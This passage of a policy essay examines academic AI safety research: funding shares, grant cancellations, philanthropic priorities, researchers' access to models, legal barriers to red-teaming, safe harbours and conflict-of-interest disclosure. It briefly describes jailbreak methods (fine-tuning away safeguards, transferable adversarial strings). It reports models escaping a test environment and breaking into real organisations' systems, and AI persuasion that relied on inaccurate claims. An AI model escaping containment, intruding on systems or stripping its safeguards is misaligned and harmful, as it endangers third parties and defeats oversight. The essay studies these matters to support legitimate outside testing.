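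Outsiders can check whether a funder meets a fixed share, and the amount grows with the budget. But nothing in the paper shows why the right figure is a third and not a fifth or a half. A funder could also meet the requirement by counting more work as safety research. Safety research made up 6.4 or 12.4 percent of the same conferences in 2025, depending on the definition, and a funder under pressure would choose the wider one. Some research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. A uniform share also makes little sense for an agency that mainly funds the use of AI to spot crop diseases.

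Chesterman and Loy reported that the US government's 2021 budget for academic AI research outside defence was $1.5 billion. Under the proposal, a third of that, $500 million, would go to safety. Nobody publishes how much of the budget goes to safety now. If it matched safety's share of American AI articles, 4.5 percent, it would be about $68 million, and the proposal would require more than seven times as much. This is only a rough guide, because some papers cost far more than others.

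Finding enough good projects would be hard at first. Britain's Alignment Project received 800 applications from researchers around the world, and its grants averaged about £450,000. Funding every application at that average would have cost about £360 million, or $480 million. A single year of the American third could have paid for them all, including the roughly 700 that failed to make the shortlist. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British fund covers only alignment and control, while the proposal also covers bias, misuse and defences against attack. But it supports raising the share over several years, while universities train people to do the work.

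Spending a third on safety looks manageable on a smaller scale. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reported on new British funding for two university laboratories. A third of that £60 million would be £20 million, about three quarters of the Alignment Project's funding. However, the large funders that have come forward since 2024 have announced sums for safety rather than shares of their AI budgets, so the public cannot tell whether safety spending is growing faster than the rest of their spending.

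### When a government withdraws the money

Public funding frees researchers from companies and donors but exposes them to politics. On April 18, 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. It began cancelling grants that didn't fit its new priorities, and by summer it had ended more than 1,500. Many of these concerned diversity or science education, not misinformation, so the total greatly overstates the loss to research on AI harms. But AI safety, broadly defined, includes misinformation, and the foundation had objected to the aim of the research rather than its quality.

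The first courts to rule reached different results. In June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered several agencies, including the foundation, to restore grants to University of California researchers while the case continued. She found that the researchers were likely to show the government had acted unlawfully, partly because it had sent form letters that didn't explain what was wrong with each project. In August, Judge John Cronan in New York refused a similar request from 16 states, in part because disputes over money owed under grants probably belonged in a different court. Neither ruling settled whether the cancellations were legal, and in the meantime a scientist's chance of getting a grant back depended on who had sued and where.

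A university that accepts a duty to study AI harms needs some funding that no single government can cancel. A reserve that pays a team's salaries for a year would let the team finish a study, or at least publish what it had. Many public universities would need a foundation's help to build a reserve.

### Whether philanthropists favour some dangers

Foundations can fund safety research when governments withdraw, but critics say they have their own preferences. Silva argues that money and political influence have helped the safety movement shift attention from present harms, above all those to Black people, to imagined catastrophes. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the count, 8 mentioned race in the title or abstract and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions normally class social bias as ethics rather than safety. But even papers showing that safety measures such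 as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English called this an ethics problem.

Researchers' worries also differ from those of the largest donors. The $160 million for Resolution went to alignment. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3 percent of AI researchers in a survey named existential risk when asked what worried them most. More mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, and far more were concerned about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory.

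The publication record only partly supports the critics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. One foundation clearly dominates philanthropic funding for safety research, but 120 is only about 5 percent of the safety papers, too few to explain why the whole field grew. Work on catastrophic risks has not crowded out published work on other risks either. Silva counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years, and very few of the safety papers dealt directly with scheming or biological weapons.

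Donors can also defend an uneven portfolio. A foundation does more good by funding what others neglect than by copying the average researcher's concerns, and a survey of those concerns doesn't measure how large a danger is. This defence works as long as someone else funds the rest. After the cancellations of 2025, a philanthropist who had left misinformation research to the National Science Foundation could no longer assume that the agency would fund it.

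## Whether academics can see enough of AI systems to warn about them

Even researchers with secure funding can warn only about dangers they can observe. A university's duty to warn means little if its researchers learn of a danger only after the damage is done. Companies own most of what these researchers would need to observe.

### What universities lack

In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson wrote in *Science* that industry had come to dominate the main inputs to modern AI research: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. They reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. According to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, they worried that public-interest alternatives to important AI tools would become scarce.

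Public supercomputers are far smaller than those of AI companies. Isambard-AI, which researchers across Britain share, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. By then xAI had about 200,000 in one data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The gap in data may be harder to close, because a bigger research budget can't buy a company's records. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the European Union (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026), and only OpenAI can study those users' conversations as a whole.

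These shortages rule out some research. No university could train a frontier model several times to find out which training method makes it deceptive. Testing a finished model costs far less, and the main obstacle is access.

### What each level of access reveals

Anyone can open a chatbot or an image generator and record what it does. That was enough for the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to report that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". But a researcher can't tell from the chat window what caused the output. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a refusal may come from the model, from a separate filter or from the interface. The company can also replace the model overnight, making the test impossible to repeat.

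A programming interface lets researchers use their own software to send a model thousands of requests under controlled conditions. Some interfaces also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The flaw was a danger to the public because any paying customer could have done the same.

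When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, researchers can run the model on their own machines. The developer can't cut off their access or change the version they are studying, and they can inspect the calculations inside. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of apparent gibberish that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed systems, including ChatGPT. Studying open models can therefore reveal flaws in closed ones, but not a danger that appears only in a company's most capable system.

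Some harms leave clear traces only in internal records. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done in July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. The organisations might have noticed an intruder, but they could hardly have known it was a model taking a test. University researchers generally don't have the employee-like access that METR's evaluators now have at Anthropic.

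Internal records can also show how common a harm is. Bengio and colleagues found that the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. Academics can therefore warn the public that these harms occur, but can't say how much to worry about them.

Academics also tend to get a model when everyone else does. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some models before release, but only because the companies let it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If releasing a model creates the danger, as with one that helps novices make a pathogen, a warning based on the released product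 may come too late. Bad medical advice causes harm more gradually, so outsiders have time to find it and prevent much of the harm.

### Measuring persuasion from outside

Academics can learn a lot about AI systems without a company's internal records. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers came from Oxford, the AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The AI Security Institute supported the work.

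In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from that of having a conversation.

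The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of them then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the same AI, which still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards.

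The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. The lead probably came from the volume of information, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

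The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

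The study is good evidence that AI can out-argue experts in writing. It is weaker evidence about elections, because participants were paid to hold long conversations with a stranger, and few voters would do that unprompted. The effect on real politics depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots, which companies can measure far more easily than academics can. The study was also done with a government institute whose policy forbids sharing the transcripts, apart from 24 examples, so other scientists can rerun the analysis but can't read most of the conversations.

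### How companies and the law can stop a test

Companies can stop this kind of research through the terms of service that every user accepts. Longpre and 22 colleagues, including Southen, compared the policies of seven developers. They found that the terms of leading companies prohibited testing for most of the sensitive flaws, for example by getting around a model's safeguards. They knew of public-interest researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney had suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

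This evidence comes from the experience of the group and its colleagues, so it doesn't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out anyone the rules deterred from starting. Longpre and colleagues also suspected that researchers choose milder tests to avoid trouble, which would leave the worst flaws for criminals to find.

Researchers who test AI systems also risk being sued under two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who enter its computers without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Applying the first statute to someone who tricks a chatbot is legally complicated, but the risk is real. When OpenAI tried to get part of the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's tests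 of its model amounted to hacking.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The office's Suzy Wilson said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own online platforms, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as good news because it suggests that ordinary testing doesn't break this law. But companies can still suspend researchers' accounts.

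Researchers whose method does break a digital lock need an exemption and face a long wait, because the U.S. Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. According to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the current round closed on August 24, 2026, and that round will set the exemptions until October 2030.

### The Ad Observatory

A company may not need the courts to block outside research, as two computer scientists at New York University learned. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy gave volunteers a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. The project, called the Ad Observatory, let outsiders study how campaigns targeted voters.

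In October 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop because its terms forbade automated data collection, but the researchers carried on. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts, citing users' privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. Privacy was a legitimate concern, but two days later an official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Closing the accounts also cut the team off from other Facebook data it was using to study vaccine misinformation.

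AI companies have even more control over what researchers can see than Facebook had. As Longpre and colleagues observed, people generally need an account to use a leading model, and outsiders can't see the answers it gives to other users. Volunteers could still give researchers copies of their own chats, much as the Ad Observatory's volunteers shared the advertisements they were shown.

### Safe harbours

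Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its published rules, including rules on reporting flaws. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. Under the technical part, the company would promise not to penalise the researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake.

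In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" in their security research policies to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, so a company embarrassed by a finding could decide whether its critic had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. The university would then be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, companies could set up an appeals process, ideally with independent review.

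A safe harbour gives little help to criminals posing as researchers, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules and the law. It also can't bind prosecutors. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but it is less clear that this covers someone testing whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures.

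Companies have been slow to adopt a safe harbour for outside researchers. In July 2023 several promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists complained that few had kept the promise. It noted that over 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protections to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that the 2024 comparison found comprehensive protection at none of the seven companies.

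*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a 34-author paper that includes legal language companies can copy to protect researchers who test their AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a firm that connects companies with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to relax restrictive terms and to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies can make such commitments by contract without waiting for legislation, and can add a promise not to retaliate against critics. However, companies can usually withdraw voluntary commitments.

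### Access by right in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data. Under Article 40(4), researchers who want internal data apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Their project must study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or assess what the company is doing about it. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, for instance to protect trade secrets.

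Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access only to data that is already public on the service, but without the full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

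The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT, because it rests on the search function and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at the data-rights agency AWO, see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. If regulators decide that the ChatGPT designation covers only search, researchers could ask how ChatGPT chooses news sources but perhaps not how it talks to suicidal teenagers.

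Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act will probably yield little, because it covers only public data and most chats are private. Article 40(4) is more promising. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries are taking readers away from news sites. Even if read generously, Article 40 won't give researchers a general right to inspect models that a company hasn't released.

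### Public computers and company programmes

Public computing programmes deal with academics' shortage of hardware. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives academics computing time and passes on credits donated by AI companies. Britain has the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Such machines let universities examine open models in depth but don't give them access to closed ones. The donated credits provide that access, on terms the donors set.

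Companies also run their own access programmes, some of which offer free credits or deeper access to a released model. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that these programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. They also reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Such programmes may favour researchers the company already likes.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publicise their disagreements. They also want evaluators to disclose what access they had and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Universities could reasonably ask for the same conditions before joining an access programme.

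### What universities can do for their researchers

Before anyone tests a model, a university's lawyers can read the terms of service and help the researcher write down the purpose of the test, its limits and the plan for handling dangerous results. The researcher may later need this record to show good faith, either in court or to qualify for a safe harbour. The university should also promise legal defence in writing before any legal threat arrives. Edelson and McCoy had lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which was not their own university, but the institute can't represent everyone. In *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, it supported extending legal protections to research on AI safety.

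Universities are also customers, and a large one can ask for research rights along with student accounts. California State University's ChatGPT contract, for example, was worth about $17 million. A buyer of that size could demand permission to test the product, an independent appeal against account suspensions, and continued access to old versions so that other researchers can check results.

A small college is unlikely to get such terms alone, but a consortium might. There is a precedent in academic publishing. In 2019 the University of California let its subscriptions with the publisher Elsevier lapse over cost and open access, and two years later it got an agreement that met its main demands. The comparison is imperfect because researchers could often get articles elsewhere during the dispute, while a closed model has only one owner. Universities would also have to be willing to give up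 a product that students and staff use every day. Even a successful boycott would probably give them more access only to the products they buy. To study internal records and unreleased models, they would need legislation or a company's consent.

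## Whether company money changes what academics study and say

Many academics who want more access to AI companies' systems already take the companies' money. That money could change which questions they study, what results they report, how willing they are to criticise a company, and whether the public believes them. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a professor with a Google grant may report every result honestly but still spend ten years on a question that Google finds harmless.

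### How common company ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known early count of professors with company funding, is now mostly of historical interest. It covered 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Public CVs showed whether 149 of them had ever won a grant or award from a large technology company, and 77 (52 percent) had. Among those who had published on AI ethics since 2015, it was 19 of 33 (58 percent). The share was the same among all professors who worked on AI, so there is no sign that companies singled out the ethicists. If none of the professors with uninformative CVs had taken company money, the shares would fall to 29 percent overall and 39 percent among those who had published on AI ethics.

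In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for funders in the acknowledgements of a much larger sample, 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public bodies and nonprofits funded 51 percent. The companies' share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year in the data. The true share is probably higher, because researchers sometimes forget to name a funder, and a paper by a company's own staff may not name one.

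The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. However, the correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, which means that funding accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas put the share at 13.3 percent because they did not square the correlation. They also called company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded research more than average, but by their own measure, papers with other funding and papers with none each cited their own group even more heavily.

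None of these figures can show bias. Companies may fund teams that would have done well anyway, and they release software that is widely cited, such as Meta's PyTorch. To find bias, someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers concluded about the same question.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at who employed language technology researchers, rather than who funded them. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than one in three did. Bosten and Kleinberg classify every such paper as having a conflict of interest, though they don't claim that the conflict affected the work. These are also the most visible ties to companies, since the employer's name appears under the paper's title.

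### The choice of questions

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can shift a field's attention without asking anyone to cheat. Researchers differ in which causes they suspect and which methods they like. A company funds those whose approach tends to suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. These researchers publish more and win promotion, and their students take up the same approach. Everyone involved may be sincere. For example, Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Lack of exercise does cause obesity, but the research drew attention away from sugar.

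The best evidence from the technology industry concerns social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their employees, and found at least one such author on 49 percent of the papers. The ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. That pattern would suit a company that would rather people blamed users than its algorithms. But the researchers couldn't show that the money had caused it, and people who study false headlines may need the companies' help more often.

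Nobody seems to have found as clear a pattern in AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas found only a small difference in citations, with company-funded papers directing 77 percent of theirs to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 72 percent for unfunded papers. It is also hard to say which topics would suit an AI company. The philosopher Victor Kumar has suggested that companies fund research on catastrophic risk, which might seem unwelcome to them, because it makes their technology look historically powerful.

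### Results and conclusions

Medicine has the strongest evidence that sponsors affect conclusions. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined earlier comparisons between company-sponsored drug and device studies and those without company sponsors. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Differences in the quality of the studies' methods, as measured by the usual checks, didn't explain the gap.

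The effect in tobacco research was far larger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. An article's quality, topic and year of publication made no significant difference to its conclusion once Barnes and Bero took the ties into account.

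Some causes of these gaps also exist in AI. AI companies profit from reassuring findings, choose whom to fund, and can leave inconvenient results unpublished. Researchers also have as much freedom in designing a study of a chatbot as in designing a drug trial. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give an example from Meta. Its researchers accepted a lenient standard of proof, a *p*-value below 0.1, for a benefit to users' well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta's staff and academic partners found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less. The *p*-value was 0.015, but they counted the result as not significant after correcting for the many outcomes they had tested. That correction is good practice, so the example doesn't prove bad faith, but it does show how much a study's findings can depend on the choice of standard.

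AI research differs from drug research in other ways. Drug trials mostly test whether a product beats an alternative, so a reviewer can compare hundreds of them and count the favourable results. AI papers rarely test whether a sponsor's product is safe, and a grant for computer vision research may have nothing to do with any product. Outsiders can also rerun a test on an open model in an afternoon, while few could afford to repeat a drug trial. But an AI company can close a researcher's account, whereas a cigarette company couldn't stop scientists from buying cigarettes. The gap measured in medicine is therefore a reason to suspect one in AI, but it can't be used to estimate its size. A useful study would collect safety tests of the same models by funded and unfunded teams and compare their conclusions.

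### Willingness to criticise

Researchers who hold back criticism leave no record, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The disinformation researcher Joan Donovan accused Harvard of pushing her out to please Meta after a charity run by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the university $500 million. She had been working on documents leaked from the company. Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities* (2024) reported that Harvard denies the accusation. Abdalla and Abdalla complained that the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto that got about a third of its money from industry, had kept largely quiet about its funders' ethical problems, though they conceded that the funding may not have been the reason.

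An older case from the same city is clearer. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco then withheld its usual funding from the law faculty's annual conference, and one such decision is enough for other departments to take note.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, place such pressure in a wider account of how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 tactics, including funding research and education, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their review of earlier work describes professors who draw company salaries while publishing under a university's name, and companies that sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. But their count of news stories concerns regulation and doesn't measure how academics behave. Deciding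 what counts as an instance also takes judgement. Two team members read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and make no claim about causes.

Many academics criticise AI. Kumar argues in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that most work in AI ethics is negative because journals and funders reward people for finding problems, and that a few enthusiasts with company money barely change the field's overall balance. If that is right, company money hasn't silenced AI ethics as a whole. It could still silence the people who know most about a given company's product, whose warnings matter most.

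### Whether people believe funded research

Readers discount company-funded research, sometimes too much. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of made-up drug trials that varied in quality and funder. Company funding made the doctors trust a trial less and made them less willing to prescribe the drug, and the effect was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

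Company money can also hurt a university's reputation. Data for Progress' *Accountable Allies* describes a poll of 1,230 likely American voters, who thought less of universities that took fossil fuel money for climate research. Data for Progress campaigns on the issue, and voters may feel differently about AI companies, whose products many of them use. If they don't, a university with a big AI sponsor may find that people dismiss its reassurances as bought and doubt that its warnings are independent.

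### What researchers have to disclose

The usual remedy is to make researchers disclose their ties. American researchers with federal grants first disclose them to their own university. Under the rules that cover grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, the process works like this:

1. Researchers tell the university about payments and shares worth more than $5,000 in total from any one company, and about any stake at all in a privately held company, if these relate to their work.
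2. A university official decides whether the interest could significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of the funded research.
3. If it could, the university writes a plan to manage the conflict. The plan might have someone else analyse the data, or require the researcher to sell the shares.
4. The university reports the conflict to the agency and lets members of the public find out about those of senior researchers.

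The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, has looser rules. Its usual threshold is $10,000, and universities have to notify it only of conflicts they can't manage. In both systems, the university relies mostly on what the researcher reports, and it may also be hoping for a gift from the same company.

Journals ask researchers about competing interests again when they submit a paper. *Nature* asks for those from the past three years, *PNAS* from the past four and *Science* from the past five. Among philosophy journals, *Philosophy of Science* requires a declaration from every author under its "Publishing ethics" policy. *Philosophy* also requires one, but says only that it "may be published". AI conferences, where most of the field's important papers appear, are less consistent. NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells authors to declare their funding and related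 financial interests, though they omit this from the version reviewers see so that they stay anonymous. Bosten and Kleinberg found no mandatory statement for authors at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main ones for language technology, and proposed adding a checkbox to the submission form.

Editors rarely check what authors declare. In the social media study, 49 percent of papers had a company tie, but only 20 percent disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) thought the journal's rules covered. Some of those authors might disagree, because the count includes coauthoring a paper with a company employee. The true number of ties could also be higher. The researchers checked editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14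 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Some benefits escape these rules even when everyone is honest:

- **Computing credits.** Free computing time for a laboratory usually counts as support for research, not as personal income. A researcher may have to list it on a federal grant form, but the agency sees that form and readers don't.
- **Dual posts.** A professor who works two days a week for an AI company has to tell the university. The paper may still carry only the university's name.
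- **Equity.** Shares in a young company may be worth less than the National Science Foundation's threshold when the researcher fills in the form, and millions three years later.
- **Gifts to the institution.** Rules on individual conflicts don't cover a company's gift to the university itself. A professor who has never met the donor has nothing to declare, though the dean who decides on the professor's promotion may know the donor well.

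According to an AAUP article, the businessman Charles Koch used contracts with universities to attach conditions to the professorships he funded, and many of these contracts were hard for the public to obtain.

### The philosophers' petition

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require conflict of interest disclosures. O'Connor, who also worked on both studies of technology companies' influence, described "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the past five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). About 170 people had signed the letter by the time they explained their reasons for it in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026).

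Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) reproduces the petition's central demand, that authors disclose any conflict that might reasonably appear to relate to their research. Financial conflicts include jobs, consulting, grants and investments. Non-financial conflicts include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, "in-kind access to data or models" and close friendships with a company's employees. The clause on access would cover computing credits and special permissions, which federal rules on personal finances do not, so in this respect the petition is stricter than the rules for much better-funded sciences.

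Kumar accepts that philosophers should disclose company funding, because a logically sound paper can still discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a sentence. But he thinks the clause on personal relationships goes too far, and he objects to the letter's call for retroactive disclosures because no such rule existed when older papers were written. He also argues that the Mellon Foundation, which favours social justice projects, distorts the humanities more than Google does, though he acknowledges that the letter covers all outside funders. Callender replied in the comments on his and O'Connor's post that even a small minority of biased work can do great harm, as when a handful of scientists spread doubt about climate change. That is a good answer on public policy, where a lobbyist needs only one respectable paper to cite at a hearing, but it doesn't settle whether journals'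 preference for criticism also skews philosophy.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties who signed the letter, asked where disclosure should stop in practice. He doubted that he could work out who had paid for all his conference trips over twenty years. O'Connor thought travel should count, and Callender pointed out that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas. A sensible rule would probably cover only payments above a set amount and within a set number of years, as the rules of the journals and federal agencies do.

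### Whether disclosure works

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make the person who discloses it more biased. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, and each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it up close. The experimenters paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the payment, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the payment discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than those who didn't know.

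Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, and they may feel free to mislead once they have given fair warning. Both could apply to a scientist who consults for an AI company. But a scientist's paper has to pass peer review, and other scientists can check the data, so exaggeration is riskier than it was for the students who gave advice about the value of a jar of coins.

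Later experiments suggest that the effects of disclosure depend heavily on the setting. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when somebody else disclosed the conflict. Someone reading a journal article alone should therefore feel little of it, while a minister meeting an expert in person may feel a lot. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to turn it down. This may be the best argument for disclosure in AI research, since a professor can turn down a consulting fee. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that can't do its work without a company's computers.

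Reviewers may also ignore disclosures. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues randomly chose which of a medical journal's reviewers would see authors' conflict statements. Seeing them made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the papers. The doctors in the 2012 experiment did react to disclosures, but they were no more suspicious of weak trials than of strong ones. Still, disclosure helps researchers measure the problem, because without it they could not compare funded and unfunded work.

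### Stronger rules

Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest step aside from a decision. It suits editors and reviewers because readers can't see their influence. In the social media study, editors with company ties handled 35 percent of the papers that academic editors oversaw, and none of those papers disclosed the ties. These editors also sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which editors without ties never did. Replacements would be hard to find, because almost every author with six or more papers in the sample had a company tie. Strict recusal would therefore exclude many of the most experienced people. A journal could take editors from neighbouring fields instead, though it would lose some expertise.

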